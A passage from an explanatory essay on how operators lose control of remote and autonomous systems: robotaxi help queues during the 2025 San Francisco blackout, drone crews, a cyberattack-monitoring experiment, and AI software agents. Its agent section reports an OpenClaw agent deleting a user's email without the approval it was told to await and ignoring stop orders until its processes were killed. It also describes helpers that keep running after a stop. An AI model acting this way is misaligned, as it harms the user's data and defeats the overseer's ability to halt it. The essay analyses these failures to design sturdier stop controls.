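Then something confuses the cars, and each one needs help five times as often. Requests start arriving at 5,000 an hour, and the backlog grows by about one car a second. It can't keep growing at that rate, because a stopped car sends no new requests. If W cars are waiting, only 1,000 − W are still driving, and the backlog levels off when those cars send requests as fast as the operators clear them:

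**5 × (1,000 − W) = 1,440, so W = 712**

Half the fleet is standing still after about 15 minutes, and eventually 71 percent of it.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 990 | about 10 | about half a minute |
| 2 | 720 | 280 | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 288 | 712 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 144 | 856 | 36 minutes |

Doubling the operators from 12 to 24 still leaves 424 cars waiting in the fivefold case, and keeping up takes at least 42 operators. Even if requests suddenly return to normal, the original 12 operators need almost an hour to clear the 712 waiting cars, because every car they release starts sending requests again.

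### The San Francisco power cut

Something close to this happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the city's largest robotaxi service, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

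Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that traffic signals began failing at about noon and that its cars kept operating adequately for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases.

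The figure of 1,593 counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Only 829 Waymo vehicles entered the area during those hours, although SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both wrote of more than 1,500 robotaxis. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

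The number of stops is also a poor measure of the harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the trouble. The city's emergency staff then faced a second queue on Waymo's hotline for first responders. They called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor reached an executive almost at once by another route.

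Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The two aren't entirely separate, because the software determined when the cars sent requests to operators. Waymo had set a cautious threshold for those requests when its fleet was small and, by its own account, had not yet adjusted it to the fleet's present size.

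The published numbers don't fully explain the backlog. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the staff at about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles each. At 30 seconds a request, 70 agents could handle 8,400 requests an hour, which is more than one for each of the 7,000 crossings, even if all the crossings had happened within an hour. Perhaps fewer agents were on duty in December, or requests took much longer than usual to answer, or stuck cars kept sending new ones. Waymo also told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that it sends each request only to an agent certified for that kind, so some of the 70 may not have been able to help.

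The agents' location probably mattered little on the night, although city supervisors were particularly troubled that half of them work in the Philippines. According to Waymo, a message takes about a tenth of a second longer to reach agents abroad than agents in the United States, while the cars were waiting for minutes. Having four separate sites protects against losing a building, but it didn't help here because a surge in requests reaches all four.

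### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert matters because a queue like the one in the example can halt half a fleet in 15 minutes. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. At a city hearing in March, company representatives described a new triage system and better staffing for large incidents, but they wouldn't say how many people Waymo had added or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

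Waymo also withheld the number of stops from the state commission at a January conference, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later. All seven companies questioned by Senator Markey's staff refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that rate, nobody outside a company can calculate how large a surge its operators could absorb. Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. No federal standard for this work existed at the time.

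California moved faster. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) announced rules on 28 April that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and report immobilised vehicles. The rules also set standards for remote staff and let emergency officials declare a zone off limits, after which companies must direct their cars out of it within two minutes. These rules deal mainly with the hotline. A company could answer every firefighter within 30 seconds while its cars still waited half an hour for an agent, and a car boxed in by traffic can't leave when ordered to. The evacuation orders also need strong authentication, because a forged one could clear a district of taxis.

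Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The queue calculation supports this idea only if the backup is large, because a second centre of the same size would still leave 424 cars stopped in the fivefold case.

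### Other stalled fleets in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). The first calls came at 8:57 pm, some passengers were stranded on expressways, and nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (2026) reports that the stoppage lasted about two hours, links it to at least three crashes, and says Apollo Go cited "network issues". China then stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, and Baidu's service in Wuhan was still suspended in late April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

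Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) treats Wuhan and San Francisco as two examples of the weakness of centralised cloud systems. This may be true of Wuhan, where the cause remained unclear. In San Francisco, the operators fell behind while the computers kept working, so a backup server would not have helped.

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026. Dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nothing in that account suggests that operators were overloaded, but it does show that waiting in traffic also drains a car's battery. Later that month, the mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after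 Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Overload on purpose

The San Francisco blackout was an accident, and no evidence has emerged that anyone attacked the cars in Wuhan. Still, the blackout suggests how someone could overload operators deliberately. An attacker would need to create a situation that makes many machines ask operators for help at the same time, which requires no transmitter or password. Cars that run the same software tend to become uncertain in the same situations, so their requests arrive together.

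Such an attack is difficult because it has to affect many vehicles at once. Confusing one taxi is easy, but operators hardly notice one more request, and blacking out a third of a city is much harder than jamming a radio. More plausibly, an attacker would wait for a storm, a blackout or a festival and add to a load that is already near the limit.

In war, decoys are a cheaper way to overwhelm operators. Suppose a drone operator needs 30 seconds to examine each possible target that the software finds. Checking ten real vehicles takes five minutes, but if the enemy sets out 90 decoys among them, checking them all takes 50 minutes, and some of the real vehicles will have left by then. The decoys use up the operator's time even if the operator recognizes every one. Under that pressure, operators may start approving requests without looking properly, which is also a risk for anyone who approves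 the actions of software agents.

### Triage and fewer requests

Triage means answering requests in order of importance instead of order of arrival. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, robots surveyed an area much faster when an algorithm scheduled the operator's work than when the operator served the robots first come, first served. Part of the gain can come from doing short jobs first. If one request takes 60 seconds and two others take 10 seconds each, serving the long one first means the three finish after 60, 70 and 80 seconds, an average of 70. Serving it last reduces the average to about 37.

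But the shortest job may not be the most urgent. A taxi blocking the exit of a fire station should come before one in a parking bay, even if its request takes longer to answer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, so the order in which agents freed them mattered. A system that handles each car separately can't find that order. Triage also adds no capacity, and an attacker who learns what counts as urgent can make false alarms look urgent too.

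Operators are less likely to be overwhelmed if machines send fewer requests. When requests rise fivefold, software that resolves four out of five on board returns the load to normal with no extra staff. One answer can also serve many machines, as when Waymo marks a region as blacked out.

The drawback is that one wrong answer also reaches many machines. In the December blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where "treat it as a four-way stop" is the wrong instruction. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026, a software update, partly because of how its cars handle manually controlled intersections. A fleet-wide instruction should therefore carry an expiry time and exceptions, and the cars must still be able to request help with those exceptions.

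Designers can also make an unanswered request less harmful. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that if a truck gets no reply, it carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. It usually can where there is a wide shoulder, but in a gridlocked city there may be nowhere to go, so it helps more to act early and stop sending cars into the area.

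### Hunting the crews

An enemy can also attack the operators themselves. Russia's Rubicon centre, a drone formation set up in 2024, has made Ukrainian drone crews one of its main targets. Radio signals, strands of optical fibre and supply vehicles can all reveal a crew's position. Once Russian reconnaissance finds the crew, a strike can end its control of all the drones it is flying, even though the radio links still work.

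Armies can replace a cheap drone within days, but training a skilled pilot takes far longer. The threat of attack also reduces flying time, even if the enemy never fires. A crew that spends 20 minutes of every hour moving to a new position loses a third of its time.

The more machines an operator supervises, the more valuable a target that operator becomes. If one person supervises 20 drones, a single strike on that person leaves all 20 without direction. An army that uses autonomy to save on people should therefore put some of the savings into spare operators at other sites.

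Crews usually protect themselves by keeping the pilot, the engineer and the commander apart, so that one strike can't kill them all. Some pilots can work over a network from a city far behind the front. Dispersal reduces the danger to people but lengthens the control link, leaving it more exposed to jamming and outages. A pilot 300 km away is safe from most drones but depends on servers and satellites that a pilot in a nearby trench may not need.

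### Malware at Creech

The control station is a computer, and attackers can reach it in the same ways they reach other computers. In September 2011 the US Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew Predator and Reaper drones over war zones. Wired, which broke the story that October, reported that the program recorded pilots' keystrokes and kept returning after technicians removed it. The Air Force called it a common nuisance, a credential stealer that had arrived on portable drives, and said the infected ground computers were separate from the system pilots used to fly the aircraft. Neither Wired nor the Air Force reported that a crew had lost control of a drone.

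The crews went on flying, so by either description this was not a control attack. But it showed that malware could reach a drone unit's computers on the drives that staff carried from one computer to another. Malware designed to attack the stations could have shut them down or altered what they displayed. A stolen password may also let an attacker log in as the operator or lock the operator out.

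### Choosing a recovery under cyberattack

A false display is harder to deal with than a blank one, because the operator first has to notice that it is false. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) outlines a planned experiment on this problem, designed by University of Virginia researchers for the Systems Engineering Research Center, a university network that works for the Pentagon. A pilot searches a battlefield for wounded soldiers with one or two simulated drones. Malicious software secretly changes the route, and the attacker may also alter the display to hide the detour. A monitoring program called Sentinel, on a separate computer, looks for inconsistent data, raises an alert and suggests remedies.

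The pilot can then reset the navigation software and reload the original route, steer by hand, land, call in another drone, abandon the mission or ignore the alert. For some of these options, Sentinel predicts how much of the system will work afterwards and how many minutes the recovery will take, with a margin of error. The pilot can also run checks before trusting a repair, but these make the wounded wait longer.

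Sentinel is deliberately unreliable in the 12 planned scenarios, which consist of three real attacks with an alert, three without one, three false alarms and three uneventful flights. It is wrong half the time whether or not it issues an alert, so a pilot who simply obeys it does no better than chance. This is a good test of whether pilots check for themselves, but a poor guide to how they would treat a monitor that is nearly always right, where the greater danger is that they stop checking. The plan also varies ten factors across only 12 scenarios, which is an efficient way to find out which factors matter but can't clearly show how they combine.

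A later technical report, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), describes the test with pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Its abstract presents the claim that pilot and Sentinel together outperform either alone as a hypothesis, not a result. Kim and colleagues report that the team's earlier research found that operators without dedicated training neither respond to a detected cyberattack in time nor choose remedies reliably. These operators don't know what such attacks can do, how well the remedies work, or how fast the attacker may react. A force that buys a monitor like Sentinel should therefore also budget for training.

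### Taking over again

An operator who returns to a machine after a gap must find out where it is and what is around it, work out what that means for the task, and predict what will happen next. Psychologists call this understanding situation awareness. Rebuilding it takes time, and an operator who acts too soon can give a wrong order, especially if she is relying on her memory of the scene before the gap.

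The time an operator takes to understand a request is part of interaction time. If each request in the taxi example takes 30 seconds to understand and another 30 seconds to answer, 12 operators can handle only 720 requests an hour, and 280 cars are left waiting on an ordinary day.

A restored link can therefore cause an overload. If the whole fleet loses contact for ten minutes, about 150 cars have requests waiting when contact returns, and the 12 operators need about 18 minutes to catch up, even if they understand each scene immediately. The display can shorten this by showing what has changed since the last contact, what the machine did by itself, and which decisions are pending and by when, with the age of every picture clearly marked. A short replay of the minutes before a request often explains more than the live view.

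An operator who takes over a machine from another station faces the same difficulty, without ever having seen the task. The new station needs valid keys, the current plan and the limits of any approval, and its operator needs a briefing. Exactly one station should be in command at any moment. If the old station gives up control before the new one confirms that it has taken over, nobody is in control. If both can send orders, the machine may receive contradictory ones.

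A backup console's settings must also match those of the console it replaces. In April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection when the pilot's console froze. The pilot switched control to the console beside it, where the camera operator had been using a lever to adjust the lens. After the switch, that lever controlled the engine's fuel, and it was in the cut-off position. The engine stopped, and the drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, without injuring anyone. The backup console worked, but the checklist required the pilot to match its levers to those on the first console before switching, and the pilot had not done so.

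## What corresponds to a cut link in AI agents that run as software?

The operator of an AI agent on a computer can lose control of it, just as a pilot can lose control of a drone. Such an agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task step by step, by running commands, sending messages or filling in forms, while a person sets the goal and approves some of the steps. The control link is everything between that person and the program.

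### The approval page, the log and the stop button

Suppose an accountant uses an agent to pay a company's suppliers. The agent runs on a rented server, reads the invoices and prepares the payments. An approval page shows her each amount and recipient. When she clicks "yes", the message travels along the command channel, which runs over the internet to a login service that checks who she is, and then to the agent's software, which releases the payment.

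The return channel is the log, a running list of what the agent has done. If the bank's software records each payment, the accountant sees what the agent paid, but if she relies on the model's own summary, she may not notice a payment that the summary leaves out.

The operator also needs a way to stop the run, which may be a button on the approval page, a word typed into a chat or the server's power switch. The button is convenient, but it stops working if the page goes down.

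The accountant can lose control in three ways. The agent may wait for an approval that can't arrive, for instance because the approval page is down. Suppliers are then paid late, but no money is sent by mistake. The agent may instead continue without approval, because its software treats a missing reply as approval or has lost the rule that it must ask, and wrong payments go out until someone notices. Or the accountant's order to stop may have no effect, because it is stuck in a queue or reaches only one of several copies of the agent. An attacker who takes the approval page offline can cause late payments or unapproved ones, depending on the agent's design.

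### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue was using OpenClaw to sort her email when it continued without approval and then kept running despite her orders to stop. Fortune (2026) describes Yue as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, reproduced the Meta AI director's posts and described her screenshots. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it began running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on.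 "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote afterwards. She ran to the computer, a Mac mini, and the agent stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

In Yue's account, no attacker was involved, so this was not a control attack. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) calls it a malfunction and reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

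Yue blamed compaction for the missing approvals. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's software compresses earlier text when a long session fills that space. Her instruction was lost when this happened. The same setup had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something.

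Whatever the exact cause, the approval rule existed only as a sentence in a conversation, and the agent could delete email the whole time. Such a rule is especially weak for an inbox, because outsiders control how much email arrives.

Her stop orders probably failed for a similar reason. Right after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added phrases including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list its software treats as stop commands, which suggests that the earlier software had passed both to the model as ordinary messages. *Command queue*, in OpenClaw's current documentation, explains that an ordinary message normally reaches a busy model only after the commands already running have finished. A command that loops until the inbox is empty could therefore finish before the model reads "stop".

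Unauthorised people could also trigger the stop phrases, as they could the Polish railways' radio-stop signal. GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security notice of 2 March, reported this flaw in every version before 2026.3.1. In June, the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix for another fault, which had made the stop command useless during a long compaction that the user had started.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

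Yue could run to her computer, but the accountant can reach her server only through the provider's systems, because it is in someone else's data centre.

Those systems failed in Northern Virginia shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on. Two copies of a program were updating the database's internet address. The slower copy overwrote a new version of the address with an old one, which the faster copy then deleted as out of date. That left the database without an address, and software could not find it until 2:25 am.

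Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but many of their owners couldn't reach the controls. Some customers, including some whose machines were in other regions, couldn't sign in to the management console until 1:25 am. An agent on one of those machines could have kept working while its owner was locked out.

A shutdown order might not have worked either. Amazon's management software holds a lease on each physical server, a permission that lapses unless the software renews it every few minutes. During the outage, leases began to run out, and the virtual machines on a server without a lease could not change state, for example by shutting down, until the server got a new one. But an owner still connected to the machine itself could have stopped the agent's program there, as Yue did.

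Customers also couldn't open a support case until 2:40 am. Amazon's support centre switched to a backup region as planned, but a program that looks up customers' accounts then returned incorrect data, which blocked legitimate users. The designers had arranged to bypass that program only if it failed to respond.

### Permissions that run out

A lease can also protect the operator. Suppose the bank lets the accountant's agent make payments for ten minutes at a time, and the approval software renews this permission every two minutes while she is signed in. If the link fails, the agent can no longer make payments after eight to ten minutes, without needing a stop order. This works like a heartbeat, except that the timer runs in the bank's software, so a fault in the agent can't disable it.

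An agent that makes ten payments a minute can still make 100 before a ten-minute permission expires. A shorter permission reduces that number but makes brief network faults more disruptive. A better limit combines time with a count, such as ten minutes or 20 payments, whichever comes first.

Expiring permissions can make recovery harder. When Amazon's database came back, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out before the software could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. This kind of backlog doesn't clear by itself. Suppose a program handles 100 requests a second, and each request expires after 30 seconds. If 10,000 arrive at once, 3,000 succeed. The other 7,000 expire and their senders try again, but the program spends 70 seconds processing the expired requests before it reaches the new ones. By then the new requests have expired too,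 so the program never catches up.

Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am they began limiting new requests and restarting the management software, which emptied its queues. Every server had a lease by 5:28 am, three hours after the database recovered. Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, took longer. Credentials had expired on some of its machines, so its software tried to replace those machines, but new ones wouldn't start. Amazon restored the last of the affected customers' systems at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 25 hours after repairing the original fault.

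A designer should therefore let permissions expire for actions that can wait, such as payments and deletions, and be more careful about expiring permissions a system needs to keep running. Systems should also renew permissions at random times after an outage, so that the requests don't all arrive together.

### Where the stop acts

An operator can stop an agent at several levels:

| Stop control | What it stops | What may continue |
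|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | Whatever the model then decides not to do | Commands already running |
| A stop command in the agent's software | The current run and its queue | Anything the software fails to cancel |
| Ending the processes on the computer | Everything on that computer | Copies and jobs elsewhere |
| Withdrawing the agent's access at the bank or mail service | Further actions there by any copy using that access | Payments or emails already sent |

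Controls further down the table depend less on the agent's own software, but they are cruder. Withdrawing access to a mailbox may lock out other programs that use the same password, so each agent should have its own credentials. The operator also needs to be able to use the control from wherever she is, unlike Yue, whose reliable way to stop her agent was in another room.

The route to that control shouldn't depend on the systems that run the agent. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025), head of the internet company Cloudflare, described how customers could not sign in to its control panel because the login page used a Cloudflare security check that had also failed. Customers who were already signed in didn't have to pass that check. The same outage took down ChatGPT, according to BeyondMachines' *Cloudflare outage brings down major websites Including Twitter, ChatGPT,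 and Spotify*, so an AI service and the controls around it can fail together. The accountant could have a second route, such as phoning the bank and giving a password agreed in advance. She should test it occasionally, because a password unused for two years may no longer work.

### Actions that can be undone

An operator who can undo an action has more time to catch a mistake. An agent can move email to the trash instead of erasing it, save a draft instead of sending it, or schedule a payment for the next morning. If the link fails in the afternoon, the operator has until morning to cancel the payment.

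This works only if someone checks before the deadline. A trash folder that empties itself after 30 days doesn't protect someone who notices on day 40 that a message is missing. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, can't be undone and should need approval every time. The delay also means that a supplier who needs the money today has to wait until tomorrow.

### Pausing is easier, stopping everything is harder

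A drone that loses its operator must still fly or land somewhere, but most software can pause between steps and lose only time. A software agent that loses its link should therefore usually wait.

Pausing is not always safe. An agent that stops after making a payment but before recording it may pay again when it resumes. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number so that the bank's software can reject a repeat. An agent that manages a building's heating needs a safe fallback setting, much like a vehicle, because it can't just pause in freezing weather. An approval can also become outdated during a long pause, so the agent should ask again if the amount or the recipient's details have changed.

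The analogy with vehicles fails in the other direction because an agent needn't be in one place. In February, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that lets an agent start helper agents, which can start helpers of their own. The documentation now lists a default limit of eight helpers running at once per agent. Two levels could total 72 helpers (8 + 64), although a separate limit may keep the number lower. Stopping the agent the operator is talking to isn't enough if its helpers keep running.

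Queued jobs can also keep an agent working after a stop command. If the command ended the active job first, the next one could start, so OpenClaw cancels the queued jobs before it stops the active one. A job that OpenClaw has accepted can continue after the user closes the chat window, but withdrawing the user's access blocks further actions, including those of helpers.

Switching off the computer may only postpone a job. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for version 2026.9.2 list a feature that resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart, though according to the documentation an explicit stop remains final. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic's Cowork, another agent, runs a missed scheduled task as soon as the computer wakes up. During the Amazon outage, jobs piled up in queues and ran hours later, when some of the people who requested them may no longer have wanted them. Queued jobs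 should therefore carry an expiry time, as should orders to a drone.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on human oversight and robustness only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of high-risk systems: stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but a personal email assistant would not.

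The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A chat message that the model may not read until it has finished its task would hardly satisfy this requirement. The article doesn't specify what a system must do when its overseer can't reach it, though one can argue that a system nobody can reach is not under effective oversight and so must stop.

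The robustness duty in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in themselves or their surroundings. It lists redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as an optional way to achieve this. Systems must also resist unauthorised people who try to change how they work by exploiting their vulnerabilities. That requirement covers a forged order, but it's less clear that it covers an attack on a cloud provider that leaves the agent's software untouched. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

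Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and checks. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems, 16 months later than first planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Only one of the official standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Companies designing a stop control now must therefore decide for themselves what "a halt in a safe state" means for their agent.
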